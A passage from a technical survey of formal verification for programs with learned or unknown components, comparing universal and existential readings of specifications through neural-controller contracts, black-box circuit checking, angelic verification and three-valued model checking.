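| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
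| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one failure, a network's advice to the pilot changed from climb to descend, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The two "safe" results depend on assuming level flight. When the other aircraft was also climbing or descending, a partial search found failures after "do not climb" and "do not descend" as well.

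These networks, with 270 units each, are small by current standards, partly because the component check has to cover the whole range of inputs. Tools that handle far larger networks usually check only tiny neighbourhoods around particular inputs. Still, Teuber and colleagues report that earlier methods with guarantees over unlimited time had not gone beyond about 30 units in similar settings.

In a third experiment, a network trained to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. The verifier's exhaustive check still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Testing had missed the failures because they required particular sequences of gusts that random turbulence almost never produced.

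### Stating the contract once

The rule requires the program proof and the component check to use the same specification, but in practice the two run in different tools with different input languages. According to Daggitt and colleagues (2026), the VerSAILLE studies joined the two results by a pen-and-paper argument, so no tool checked that the two statements matched.

Verifying the network and reasoning about the system over time realistically require separate tools. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest networks verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers had handled up to millions. Those verifiers, however, cannot carry out an induction over an unlimited number of time steps. Vehicle is a language in which the engineer writes the network's specification once. Its compiler translates the specification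 into queries for the network verifier Marabou and into a statement for a proof assistant, originally Agda. It can also generate a loss function that penalises violations during training, although such training does not guarantee that the network will meet the specification.

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 m wide, with a wind blowing from the side. At each time step, the wind changes by at most 1 and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in sideways velocity c(x, y). The car must never leave the road. The contract for the network is:

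if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

The bound of 1.25 comes from the car's motion. Let p₀ be the car's previous position and p₁ its current one. With no steering and no change in the wind, the car would move the same distance again and reach 2p₁ − p₀. Steering adds c, and the wind adds at most 1 in either direction. The network receives only the current reading x and the previous reading y. Each is off by at most 0.25, so 2x − y can differ from 2p₁ − p₀ by up to 0.75. The next position is therefore within 1.75 of c + 2x − y. If the contract keeps c + 2x − y below 1.25 in size, the car stays less than 3 m from the centre and remains on the road. The next reading is then below 3.25 in size, so the contract applies again at the following step.

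Daggitt and colleagues carried out this induction in Agda for an arbitrary controller that meets the contract. The specification is not contradictory, because the controller c = y − 2x meets the contract by making the expression zero. They then trained a three-layer network and checked it with Marabou.

A preprocessing step rescales each reading from metres, in the range −4 to 4, to the range 0 to 1 before it reaches the network, so the contract must be restated for the rescaled readings. The published version of *Vehicle* includes the two queries that Daggitt and colleagues obtained from the compiler. Both restrict the rescaled readings x₀ and x₁ to values from 0.09375 to 0.90625. The first also requires 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75, where y₀ is the network's output, and the second requires the same expression to be at least 5.25. The network meets the contract if neither query has a solution.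 An engineer who translated the contract by hand and forgot the offset would test against −1.25 and 1.25, and the result would have no bearing on the Agda proof. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for linking conditions on physical quantities to conditions on the network's inputs.

Vehicle also records a hash of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version. While the file stays the same, Agda can reuse the stored result without rerunning Marabou.

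Agda accepts the result of the network check without seeing a proof, so a bug in Vehicle or Marabou could make the combined theorem false. Marabou also handles only linear constraints, which would rule out the quadratic braking condition from the cruise control study. Daggitt and colleagues describe the car as a toy scenario. The 2026 paper adds exports to three more proof assistants (Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra) and a Rocq proof for a medical device whose behaviour follows differential equations.

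### When there is no specification at all

The universal interpretation is strictest when the specification is empty, because the program must then be safe with any component. The braking program fails this test, but some useful properties pass it. Suppose an agent program gets a command from a language model, stores it, shows it to the user, and runs the stored text once the user approves. Any command the program runs is the same one the user saw, whatever the model returns.

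Mathur and colleagues studied which properties of this kind a computer can verify with no help from the user, not even an invariant. Their programs have variables, function calls, equality tests, branches and loops. Every function is uninterpreted, including addition and comparison, so a number such as 30 has no special meaning.

One of their examples walks along a chain of records, where n(x) is the record after x, to find the record two places before a given record z:

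```
assume(x != z);
y = n(x);
assume(y != z);
y = n(y);
while (y != z) {
    x = n(x);
    y = n(y);
}
```

The property is that z = n(n(x)) at the end. It holds for every function n, because y starts two steps ahead of x and both advance one step each round.

A verifier cannot try every possible n, but for any single run it needs to consider only the interpretation in which no two expressions are equal unless the equality tests that the run has passed force them to be. For example, if the run has established x = y, then n(x) = n(y) follows. If the run's inequality tests fail in this interpretation, they fail in all the others too, and the run is impossible. Loops are still difficult because they have infinitely many runs, which can compute ever more expressions. Mathur and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every program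 of this kind.

They then identify a class of programs, called coherent programs, for which an algorithm exists. Every run of a coherent program satisfies two conditions. One is the memoizing condition, which requires that whenever the program computes a value it has computed before, some variable still holds that value. The example above violates this condition because it stores n(x) in y, overwrites y, and later computes the same value again in the loop. Adding a variable g that keeps the old value of y makes the program coherent without changing what it does.

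The other condition, early assumes, requires that when an equality test establishes that x = y, every value the run has already computed from x or y is still in some variable. Suppose a program computes f(x), overwrites it with f(f(x)), and then tests whether x = y. If they are equal, then f(x) = f(y), but f(x) is no longer in any variable, so the verifier cannot record this equality.

Under both conditions, the verifier can process a run one statement at a time and store only a summary of how the current variables relate to one another. There are finitely many such summaries, so the verifier can cover all runs of a loop. This also addresses the difficulty Horn-clause tools have with loops, where keeping a function consistent seems to require recording every earlier call.

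Verification of coherent programs is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the program's size, but it is as hard as any problem that can be solved this way, and the running time may be exponential. With recursive function calls, it becomes EXPTIME-complete, so solving it takes exponential time in the worst case. An algorithm can also decide whether a program is coherent, and whether adding a given number of extra variables like g would make it so. Verification is undecidable for programs that satisfy only one of the two conditions for coherence.

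These results make it possible to fully automate the verification of properties that concern only which values are equal. A property that depends on what the component's output means, such as whether an estimate is close enough to the truth, still needs a contract.

### When a weak contract fails a sound program

Critics of the universal reading object that it rejects programs that work. Suppose the installed estimator errs by up to 15 m on distant obstacles but never by more than 5 m on obstacles closer than 30 m, and that with this estimator the car always brakes in time. If the contract states only the overall bound of 15 m, the verifier still reports a violation, such as one where the estimate is 31 m and the true distance is 16 m. The installed estimator would never return 31 m at that distance, so this is a false alarm.

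Defenders reply that the engineer was confident because the estimator does not overestimate short distances by much, a fact that the contract omits and the counterexample helps to find. Adding the clause "the error is at most 10 m whenever d is at most 20" makes the program proof succeed, and the installed estimator meets the clause easily. The clause also rules out a later update from the supplier that overestimates by 12 m at a distance of 20 m. Under the old contract, that update would pass the component check even though the car would no longer brake.

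The main study by Prebet and colleagues supports this reply. They proved an envelope safe for a car on a motorway and then trained a network in a standard driving simulator. The verifier found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network left the envelope. Looking for the causes, they discovered that the simulator did not match the written specification of the task:

- In the simulator's default setting, the command "brake" only lowered a target speed. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and accelerate. They changed this setting before training their own network.
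- The specification allowed the brakes to be weaker than their maximum, but the simulator always supplied full braking power.
- The simulated cars in front rarely braked hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to react.

The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 test runs where the car in front braked hard and a crash was avoidable from the starting point. A second network, trained with more emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 such runs. The verifier still found 11,059 regions where the second network left the envelope, and simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. In this case, the failed check revealed a real danger that the tests had missed.

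But a broken contract is not always dangerous. For the first network, Prebet and colleagues simulated an example from each of the 14,917 regions and obtained 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. The other regions may contain crashes that these simulations missed, or the envelope may forbid actions that are harmless in practice. The assume-guarantee rule cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it applies only when the component check passes.

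A failure also does not show which side is wrong. From some of the second network's failure regions, the simulated car crashed even under maximum braking, which contradicted the dL proof. This happened because the simulator calculated motion in coarse time steps. With finer steps, maximum braking prevented the crash, but in almost all of these cases the car still crashed when the network was in control. Prebet and colleagues also ask whether they should have written a different model instead of changing the simulator's commands to fit the specification. They could answer this because the task came with a specification document, which many projects lack.

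The defenders' reply therefore works best when someone can state the missing assumption and check it on the component, which is often possible for a distance estimator or a steering network. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to computer vision and language processing, which usually lack clear criteria of correctness. An engineer who cannot write down what the component gets right learns from the failed proof that the program depends on something unstated, but has no contract to repair the proof with. Adding assumptions until the proof succeeds is also unsafe, because contradictory assumptions make any program pass.

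## The case for asking whether some interpretation is safe

When a universal proof fails, the engineer may decide to train a better estimator. This can help only if some allowed estimator makes the car safe. If the specification requires an overestimate of at least 15 m, no allowed estimator does. A "no" under the existential reading covers every allowed component, as a "yes" does under the universal reading, and an engineer can obtain it before building any of them. Supporters of the existential reading act mostly on this negative answer.

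### Circuits with missing blocks

Hardware engineers ask this question about unfinished circuits, whose missing parts they call black boxes. In *Symbolic Model Checking for Incomplete Designs With Flexible Modeling of Unknowns*, Nopper and Scholl (2013) call a property realizable if at least one way of filling the boxes gives the circuit that property, and valid if every way does. These correspond to the existential and universal interpretations when the specification places no constraints on the boxes. If a required property is not realizable, the mistake is in the finished part of the circuit, and the teams designing the missing parts cannot fix it.

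The same test helps locate faults. An engineer who suspects one region of a faulty circuit replaces that region with a black box. If nothing that could fill the box would make the circuit correct, there must be a fault elsewhere. For a program that misbehaves with its learned component, the test shows whether retraining that component could fix the problem.

In *Checking Equivalence for Partial Implementations* (2001), Scholl and Becker developed a series of such tests for circuits without memory, using a complete reference circuit as the specification. The simplest test gives every box output the value "unknown" and passes it through the gates. An AND gate with one input at 0 still outputs 0, so some results are definite despite the boxes. A definite result that differs from the reference proves an error. When the same unknown signal reaches both inputs of an XOR gate, the output must be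 0 because the two inputs are equal, but the test reports "unknown". Giving each box output its own variable solves this. A further refinement considers all the circuit's outputs together, because two outputs may require the same box to compute different functions.

The most accurate test also accounts for which signals reach each box. In one example, the box receives only x₆ and x₇. When both are 1 and x₄ and x₅ are 0, the box has to output 0 if x₈ is 0 and 1 if x₈ is 1, which no function of x₆ and x₇ can do.

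To compare the tests, Scholl and Becker took eight benchmark circuits, moved 10% of the gates into boxes and made random changes to the remaining gates. They repeated this for five random choices of boxes per circuit, with 100 changes each:

| Test | Errors found, one box | Errors found, five boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random inputs, one "unknown" value | 63% | 53% |
| All inputs, one "unknown" value | 81% | 72% |
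| A separate variable for each box output | 82% | 76% |
| All circuit outputs together | 84% | 80% |
| Each box limited to the signals it receives | 91% | 89% |

The last test is exact when there is only one box, so a suitable box can compensate for the remaining 9% of changes. Most runs took seconds, although the last test took about 22 minutes on one circuit with five boxes. All of the tests report an error only if no filling works. But when an approximate test finds no error, a correct filling may still not exist.

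### Circuits with memory

Nopper and Scholl treat circuits with memory, which run over many steps. Their approximate method computes two sets of states. The larger set contains every state that has the property under some filling, and possibly others. The smaller set contains only states that have the property under every filling, but may omit some of them. If any starting state is missing from the larger set, the property is not realizable. If all starting states are in the smaller set, the property is valid. Otherwise, the method gives no answer.

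They tried this on an arithmetic unit with a deliberate fault in its XOR operation, after replacing the adder and the multiplier with black boxes. For 8-bit numbers, the method took 14 seconds to prove that no adder or multiplier could make the design correct, while checking the complete circuit took 2,781 seconds. For 12 bits and above, the complete check exceeded the 12,000-second limit. The check with black boxes still finished at 64 bits, taking 3,031 seconds, or 82 seconds when black boxes also replaced 12 of the 16 registers.

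An exact answer is possible if each box has limited memory, because the number of possible fillings is then finite. Nopper and Scholl move the memory outside the box, so that the box becomes a fixed table from inputs to outputs. They represent each bit of the table by a variable that keeps its value throughout a run. A box with *a* input bits and *z* output bits needs *z*·2ᵃ such variables. A model checker then computes the set of all tables for which the circuit has the property. The property is realizable if this set contains at least one table, and valid if it contains every possible table.

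The main example is an arbiter, which decides which of several clients may use a shared resource. It must never serve two clients at once, must eventually serve every client that keeps asking, and must not serve a client that has not asked. A published design for two clients uses four bits of memory, but the exact method showed that the minimum is one bit. Of the 16,777,216 possible tables with one bit, 288 work.

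For three clients, the method took 0.39 seconds to show that one bit is not enough. Checking the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible tables one by one would take 584 years at a billion per second. With two bits an arbiter exists, but proving this took almost seven hours. Nopper and Scholl could then extract a working arbiter from the result.

The number of variables doubles with each added input bit, so the exact method cannot handle a component that receives a camera image. An engineer would have to apply it to a simplified model, such as the braking program with 101 distances.

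Software developers can ask the same question, for example through generalized model checking, which looks for a suitable completion of a partial model. *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* describes an operator that stands in for missing code and supplies whatever values let the run succeed. If the unfinished program has no safe run even with this help, it is already incorrect. If it has one, that run may give the programmer an idea for the missing code.

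### One image for two distances

A camera-based estimator, like the box that does not receive x₈, may lack information it needs. Suppose that in thick fog, an obstacle at 20 m and an obstacle at 60 m produce the same image. The car must brake at 20 m but must not brake at 60 m, where stopping for no visible reason could cause a rear-end collision. The program therefore needs an estimate of at most 30 in the first case and above 30 in the second.

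Write image(d) for the image at distance d, and Good(d, x) for "the car acts correctly at distance d if the estimate is x". There are two ways to ask whether the design can work:

An estimate for each distance: ∀d ∃x Good(d, x)

One estimator for all distances: ∃h ∀d Good(d, h(image(d)))

The formula that allows a different estimate for each distance is true, since the true distance is always a good estimate. The formula that requires a single estimator is false, because h returns the same output for the foggy image at 20 m and 60 m, and that output is wrong for at least one of those distances. Only the formula with ∃h in front describes something an engineer can build. A verifier that checked the other formula would accept the design, and the developers could train networks for it indefinitely without success. They need to change something other than the network, for instance by adding a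 radar whose reading differs between the two distances. They could also drop the requirement at 60 m, and an estimator that always returns 0 would then meet the specification.

If the program has only one such component, the verifier can avoid searching for a whole function by asking about each image in turn:

∀i ∃x ∀d (image(d) = i → Good(d, x))

This requires each image i to have one estimate that is right at every distance that produces i. Scholl and Becker's most accurate test has the same structure, which is why it is exact for a single box.

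With several components, there may be no correct order for the quantifiers. Suppose one network computes x from the camera image i and another computes y from the radar echo r. A formula beginning ∀i ∃x ∀r ∃y lets y depend on the image, which the radar network never receives, while one beginning ∀r ∃y ∀i ∃x lets x depend on the echo, which the camera network never receives. In either order, the formula can be true even if no pair of networks could implement the design.

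Gitina, Reimer and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence Checking for Partial Implementations Revisited*, solve this with dependency-quantified Boolean formulas, in which each "there is" lists the variables that its choice may depend on. For the two networks, with images and echoes written as bits, the formula would begin:

∀i ∀r ∃x(i) ∃y(r)

In one example, a circuit with two black boxes must output the XOR of the signals X₁ and X₂. A NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both of its inputs are 1, combines the outputs of the boxes. One box receives X₁ and the other X₂, and both also receive a signal I, the NAND of X₁ and X₂. The formula therefore contains ∃Y₁(X₁, I) and ∃Y₂(X₂, I). Neither list of inputs includes the other, so an ordinary sequence of quantifiers cannot express the problem. The formula is true because putting a NAND gate in each box solves the problem.

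Gitina and colleagues proved that filling black boxes in a memoryless circuit is equivalent to deciding these formulas, since each problem can be translated into the other with only a linear increase in size. Both problems are NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a computer could check a guessed solution in exponential time. Here the guess is a table for each box, and each table grows exponentially with the box's number of inputs. Deciding formulas with ordinary quantifiers is only PSPACE-complete. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) shows that the problem for circuits with probabilistic parts is also NEXPTIME-complete.

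Refuting the universal reading for the same circuits is much easier, because it takes only one input to the circuit and one output from each box, and an ordinary satisfiability solver can search for these. Establishing the existential reading requires complete tables that work for every input, so at design time the engineer often has to settle for an approximate answer.

### Reporting only the alarms that no reasonable assumption removes

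When a verifier applies the universal reading to an existing program with many unknown parts, it can produce so many false alarms that its user stops reading them. Das, Lahiri and colleagues (2015), in *Angelic Verification*, call such a verifier demonic, because it assumes the worst about the unknown code. Their alternative warns the user about an assertion only if no acceptable specification of the unknown code makes the assertion hold.

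The result depends heavily on which assumptions count as acceptable. Without restrictions, the tool could remove every alarm by assuming something false. Das and colleagues therefore let the user choose a vocabulary, which limits assumptions to simple forms such as "these two pointers differ". Assumptions must also be permissive, meaning that they must not rule out behaviour the user knows to be possible. The user marks such behaviour with "angelic assertions", which no assumption may make provable. For example, assert(false) inside a branch is provable only if no run reaches that branch, so placing it there as an angelic assertion forbids any assumption that makes the branch unreachable.

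The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with no assumptions and with all of the program's own assertions switched on.
2. Ask an ordinary verifier for a run that satisfies the assumptions and fails an assertion. If there is none, stop.
3. Work backwards through the run to find a condition on the unknowns that would prevent the failure, using only the allowed vocabulary.
4. If this condition and the earlier assumptions are together permissive, add it to them. Otherwise, report the run and switch off the assertion that failed. Go back to step 2.

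The algorithm may never stop, because a program can have an unlimited number of failing runs.

Their example program could crash in several places by using a null pointer, which refers to no object. One procedure tests whether its argument is null and then uses the argument in either case. Assuming that the argument is never null would prevent the crash, but it would also make one branch of the test unreachable. The programmer presumably wrote that branch for a reason, so the tool issues a warning. Another procedure passes null directly to code that uses it. The tool warns here too, because no assumption about unknown code can prevent the crash. In a third place, the program uses a pointer returned by a library. The tool assumes that the library never returns null and issues no warning.

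Das and colleagues tested this on Windows device drivers, using Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier for comparison. That tool comes with hand-written models of the operating system, which took years to develop. From its test suite they chose 18 pairs of a driver and a property. The Static Driver Verifier had found defects in 13 pairs and none in the other five. They then ran their own tool without the models:

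| Assumptions the tool may make | Reports | False alarms | Defects missed, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (demonic) | 33 | 25 | 5 |
| Only about which pointers differ | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Only about the variables that track the property | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Both kinds | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Both kinds, with a short start-up routine | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The universal reading does not itself cause missed defects, so the five in the demonic run presumably reflect limits of the underlying verifier. Angelic verification removed all 25 false alarms but missed four real defects because its assumptions were too generous. In a simplified example, a driver releases a lock twice, acquires it once and then asserts that the lock count is above 0. The assertion holds if the count starts at 2 or more, so the tool assumes this. The count actually starts at 0. The start-up routine in the last row supplies this fact, and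 with it the tool found all 13 defects. The angelic runs were slower, taking about 13,200 seconds in total without the routine, compared with about 2,800 for the Static Driver Verifier.

A larger test covered ten Windows modules with 321,000 lines of code. Microsoft's internal tool PREfix had reported 68 possible uses of null pointers in these modules, and angelic verification matched 54 of those reports without any model of the environment. It also found 11 real defects that PREfix had missed, six of them through angelic assertions. It raised 11 false alarms, five because of missing library models and six because of a bug in the program that translated the code. The demonic run produced 396 reports, most of them false.

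Lahiri reports in his slides on *Differential program verification* that the tool found more than 100 bugs in about 100,000 lines of driver and kernel code. Lahiri, Lal and colleagues later added the method to the Static Driver Verifier, which had been hard to extend to new classes of drivers (*Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier*, 2020).

### Testing whether the specification can be met

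The existential question is also useful to engineers who want a universal proof, since a contradictory specification would make that proof trivial. To rule this out, the engineer leaves out the safety property and asks only whether an interpretation exists:

∃h Spec(h)

When the specification bounds each output separately, it is enough to find one allowed output for each distance, but the foggy image shows that this can be too optimistic. Suppose the contract limits the error to 10 m, the bound that guaranteed braking. The contract is consistent if h is a function of the distance, but contradictory if h is a function of the image, because no estimate is within 10 m of both 20 m and 60 m. The universal proof succeeds in both cases, trivially in the second, so the verdict is "safe" even though no camera-based estimator can meet the contract. The smallest error bound that allows any output for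 the foggy image is 20 m, with an estimate of 40 m, and that estimate leaves the brakes off when the true distance is 20 m. The consistency check reveals the problem before training, provided that it treats h as a function of the component's actual input.

Contradictions can also affect only part of a program. Suppose an engineer adds a stricter assumption for short distances and gets it wrong:

```
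x = h(d);
assume(d - 10 <= x && x <= d + 10);
if (d <= 20) {
    assume(x >= d + 15);
    assert(false);
}
```

Every run with d at most 20 stops at the second assume, so the braking property holds for those runs without being tested. Runs with larger distances continue, so checking only that some run completes would not reveal the problem. The assert(false) is there to expose the mistake, since the verifier can prove it only if no run reaches that line. Das and colleagues use such assertions in the same way. They place one at the start of the program to rule out contradictory assumptions, and one at the end of every block of code to rule out assumptions that make a block unreachable.

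### A different use of "existential"

Some specifications are called existential even though verifiers use them under the universal reading. *RHLE* (Dickerson, Ye and Delaware, 2020) presents a logic with two kinds of specification for library functions. A universal specification limits what a function may return, as the error bound does for h. An existential specification lists results that the function must be able to return.

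For a random number generator that receives a bound of 20, the universal specification requires every result to be from 0 to 19, so a generator that always returns 7 satisfies it. The existential specification requires each number from 0 to 19 to be a possible result, which excludes the constant generator. But it would accept a generator that can return all of those numbers and sometimes also returns 50.

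Such requirements matter for secrecy. In one of their examples, a program XORs a secret number with the result of a library function and publishes the outcome. If the function always returns 0, the program publishes the secret. If the function can return any integer, any secret could produce any published value, so an observer cannot rule out any secret from the value alone.

Dickerson and colleagues prove that if the logic derives a desired run from the existential specification, the program has such a run with every implementation that meets the specification. Cerrito and colleagues would call this an AE statement, because it claims that for every completion there is some run with the desired property. The existential reading is instead an EA statement, which claims that some completion makes every run safe. A network without random steps can be the safe interpretation that the existential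 reading looks for, but it can never meet an existential specification that requires two different results for the same input.

### What an existential "yes" does not license

An existential "yes" does not justify installing a component, even one that meets the specification, as the braking program with e = 15 shows. It also does not mean that training will find a safe component. In the two-client arbiter, fewer than two tables in 100,000 work, and a training method might not find one of them. Similarly, a program can have defects even when an angelic verifier reports none, as the four missed driver defects show.

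Das and colleagues do not dispute this. They describe their question as weaker and say they aim to find bugs with high confidence. They argue that when the environment is unknown, a conservative verifier can only report that a failure is possible, which gives the user no information. The 25 false alarms among 33 reports support this argument. Das and colleagues can also point out that the tool lists its assumptions. When the algorithm stops, it has proved that the assertions still enabled hold in every environment that meets those assumptions. Finding assumptions that complete a proof is a form of abductive inference, and an engineer can then check these assumptions against the real component.

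For a learned component, the strength of this defence depends on whether the assumptions are believable. A library's author may well have taken care never to return null, so it is reasonable to assume this. For the braking program with e = 15, the tool could assume that h(d) is at most 30 whenever d is at most 20. But nobody wrote the estimator to satisfy that condition, and the engineer needs to know whether it does. With this assumption, the tool would not report the only dangerous failure in the program. If a test has already produced an estimate of 35 at 20 m, the engineer can record this as an angelic assertion. The assumption would then rule out behaviour known to occur, and the tool would report the violation.

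## Three-valued answers that report both readings

With e = 15, the braking program fails the universal reading and passes the existential one. A verifier can report both results in a single answer: "true" if the property holds in every completion of the model, "false" if it holds in none, and "unknown" if it holds in some but not others. "Unknown" here means that the available information does not determine whether the property holds, so the engineer has to find out more about the component or change the program. This differs from an SMT solver's "unknown", which means only that the solver stopped without reaching an answer.

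Bruns and Godefroid proposed three-valued answers in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (1999) for systems with too many states for a verifier to explore fully. They represented all the unexplored states by one extra state about which nothing is known. If the verifier can still answer "true" or "false", that answer also holds for the full system. The same reasoning applies when the unknown part is a component.

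### Partial models and their completions

A Kripke structure describes a system by its states, the transitions between them, and labels that record which basic statements are true in each state. In a partial Kripke structure, a label can also be unknown.

For the braking program, let each distance d from 0 to 100 m be a state reachable from a common start state. One label records whether d is at most 20 m, which is always known, and the other records whether the car brakes. With e = 15, the braking label is true up to 15 m, where the estimate is at most 30, and false from 46 m, where the estimate is at least 31. It is unknown at the 30 distances from 16 m to 45 m.

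Transitions can be uncertain too. Godefroid, in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, distinguishes must-transitions, which the system certainly has, from may-transitions, which it possibly has. Every must-transition is also a may-transition. Suppose that in the model the car rolls 1 m closer at each step unless it brakes and stops. The move from 50 m to 49 m is then a must-transition. At 30 m, the move to 29 m and the stop are only may-transitions, because which one happens depends on the estimator.

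A completion keeps all known labels and must-transitions, makes every unknown label true or false, and uses no transition outside the may-transitions. If each unknown label gets one value, the model for e = 15 has 2³⁰ completions, about a billion. Bruns and Godefroid proved that adding information can turn "unknown" into "true" or "false" but never changes either of those answers. So if the supplier of the estimator later tightens the error bound, a program whose answer was "true" keeps that answer.

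### Two ordinary checks instead of a billion

Bruns and Godefroid showed in *Generalized Model Checking* (2000) that a verifier can run two ordinary checks instead of checking every completion. One check uses the pessimistic completion, which gives every unknown label the value that hurts the property, and the other uses the optimistic completion, which gives it the value that helps. For a property of all runs, the pessimistic completion also includes every may-transition, since each could lead to a bad state, while the optimistic completion includes only the must-transitions. The answer is "true" if the pessimistic check passes, "false" if the optimistic check fails, and "unknown" otherwise.

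| Specification of h | Certainly brakes | Unknown | Certainly does not brake | Pessimistic check | Optimistic check | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| within 10 of d | 0–20 m | 21–40 m | 41–100 m | passes | passes | true |
| within 15 of d | 0–15 m | 16–45 m | 46–100 m | fails | passes | unknown |
| at least d + 15 | nowhere | 0–15 m | 16–100 m | fails | fails | false |

For e = 15, the pessimistic check fails at the five distances from 16 m to 20 m, where the car has to brake but might not. The other 25 unknown labels don't affect the property.

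The pessimistic check needs care when a property contains "not". Suppose the car must not brake at 40 m or more. Setting the unknown labels from 40 m to 45 m to "does not brake" would help satisfy this property, so it would be the wrong choice for the pessimistic check. Bruns and Godefroid solve this by giving "brakes" and "does not brake" separate labels, and the pessimistic completion makes both false. The three-valued check still has the same complexity as an ordinary one.

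The contradictory specification from the earlier comparison, under which h(d) is both within 10 of d and at least d + 15, cannot appear in this table. At every distance, it rules out both braking and not braking, and a partial Kripke structure has no label for that. Godefroid mentions more general models, called mixed transition systems, in which a transition can be required without being permitted. They allow a fourth truth value, and some of them have no completion.

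### Why the cheap check says "unknown" too often

In the pessimistic completion for e = 15, "brakes" and "does not brake" are both false at 30 m. The statement "the car brakes or does not brake" therefore fails the pessimistic check but passes the optimistic one, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the statement is true in every completion.

This also affects useful properties. The earlier program brakes and cuts the engine power on the same estimate, so one label p can stand for both decisions. The property that the decisions agree is then "p and p, or not p and not p", which is equivalent to "p or not p". The verifier answers "unknown" from 16 m to 45 m, even though the decisions always agree.

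Bruns and Godefroid's thorough semantics removes this error by defining the answer directly in terms of the completions. The answer is "unknown" only if the property holds in one completion and fails in another.

Godefroid and Piterman, in *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited*, give an example with an unknown function f from integers to integers. Their program sets x to 1 and y to 0, then in a single step replaces x with 2f(x) and y with f(y), and then restores the starting values.

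The property is that y is odd after the second step and that, in every state, x is odd or y is even. After the second step x is twice an integer and therefore even, so y would have to be both odd and even. No function f can achieve this, so the thorough answer is "false". The check that needs less computation treats the parity of y as unknown, which makes each half of the property unknown and therefore the whole property unknown.

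According to Godefroid and Piterman, the software verifiers SLAM and BLAST cannot establish this result for every f. The tools would instead try to analyse the code of f, if it is available, and might never finish. For a learned f, the thorough semantics avoids this analysis, which might be impossible.

However, the check that takes less computation is often exact. Godefroid reports that the two semantics agree on a formula if, after every "not" is moved directly in front of a basic statement, no basic statement appears both with and without a "not". The braking property, "d is greater than 20 or the car brakes", meets this condition, as do many of the formulas that people verify in practice.

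Even the thorough semantics can miss a definite answer if the partial model leaves out part of the specification. For example, no estimator can meet the earlier requirement that h(19) + h(20) be at least 61 while braking at both distances. With e = 15, the label for braking is unknown at 19 m and at 20 m, because each distance allows either value on its own. One completion makes both labels true, so the thorough answer is "unknown", although the correct answer for the full specification is "false". Labels that are filled in separately cannot express a link between two outputs, so when the specification contains such a link, the engineer has to give the solver the original formula.

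### Generalized model checking and its cost

Generalized model checking determines whether at least one completion of a partial model satisfies a property. This is the existential reading for partial models, and the verifier needs it to compute the thorough answer. The problem is ordinary model checking when the model has no gaps, and satisfiability (whether any system could have the property) when nothing is known.

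The cost depends on the logic in which the property is written. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs with words such as "always", "eventually" and "next", and the property then has to hold on every run. Computation tree logic (CTL) can also say that some run from a given state has a property. Propositional modal logic only describes what can happen in a fixed number of steps, while the modal mu-calculus is more expressive than the other logics here. Godefroid lists these results for the cost as the formula grows:

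| Logic | Complete model | Nothing known | Partial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | linear | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Propositional modal logic | linear | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | linear | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Modal mu-calculus | in NP and co-NP | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

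A computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer to a problem in NP, or of a "no" answer to a problem in co-NP. A 2EXPTIME-complete problem can require doubly exponential time, in which the exponent grows exponentially. LTL is the only logic in the table for which a partial model is harder than both extremes.

These figures are less of a problem in practice, because formulas are usually short and models are large. For a fixed LTL safety property, Godefroid and Piterman prove that the time grows only linearly with model size. It grows quadratically for response properties, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", and for persistence properties, which require something to hold permanently from some point on. The usual alternative is to add detail to the model until the answer is definite, but each added yes-or-no distinction can double the number of states.

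Almost all of the extra computation for LTL comes from checking the existential reading. To check the universal reading, a verifier can build one model whose runs include every way of filling in the labels, then apply ordinary model checking, which is PSPACE-complete. The verifier has to run the harder existential search only if that check finds a violation and it still has to decide between "unknown" and "false".

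### Different completions, different costs

Bruns and Godefroid originally put generalized model checking for LTL at EXPTIME. Godefroid and Piterman found a mistake in the proof and raised the bound to 2EXPTIME. Cerrito and colleagues found that all four of their problems for partial models, AA, AE, EA and EE, are PSPACE-complete for LTL. Their problem EA, whether some completion has the property on every run, sounds like generalized model checking but uses a different definition of completion, so the results are compatible.

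Cerrito and colleagues fill in the given model itself, so an unknown label gets one value per state. An algorithm can guess a value for every unknown label and check the resulting model using only polynomial memory. By Savitch's theorem, an algorithm that doesn't guess also needs only polynomial memory. Polynomial memory is still enough when transitions are uncertain or states are missing.

Bruns and Godefroid accept any complete model that matches the partial one step by step. Such a model can contain several copies of the same state with different values for the unknown label, so the value can depend on how the system reached the state.

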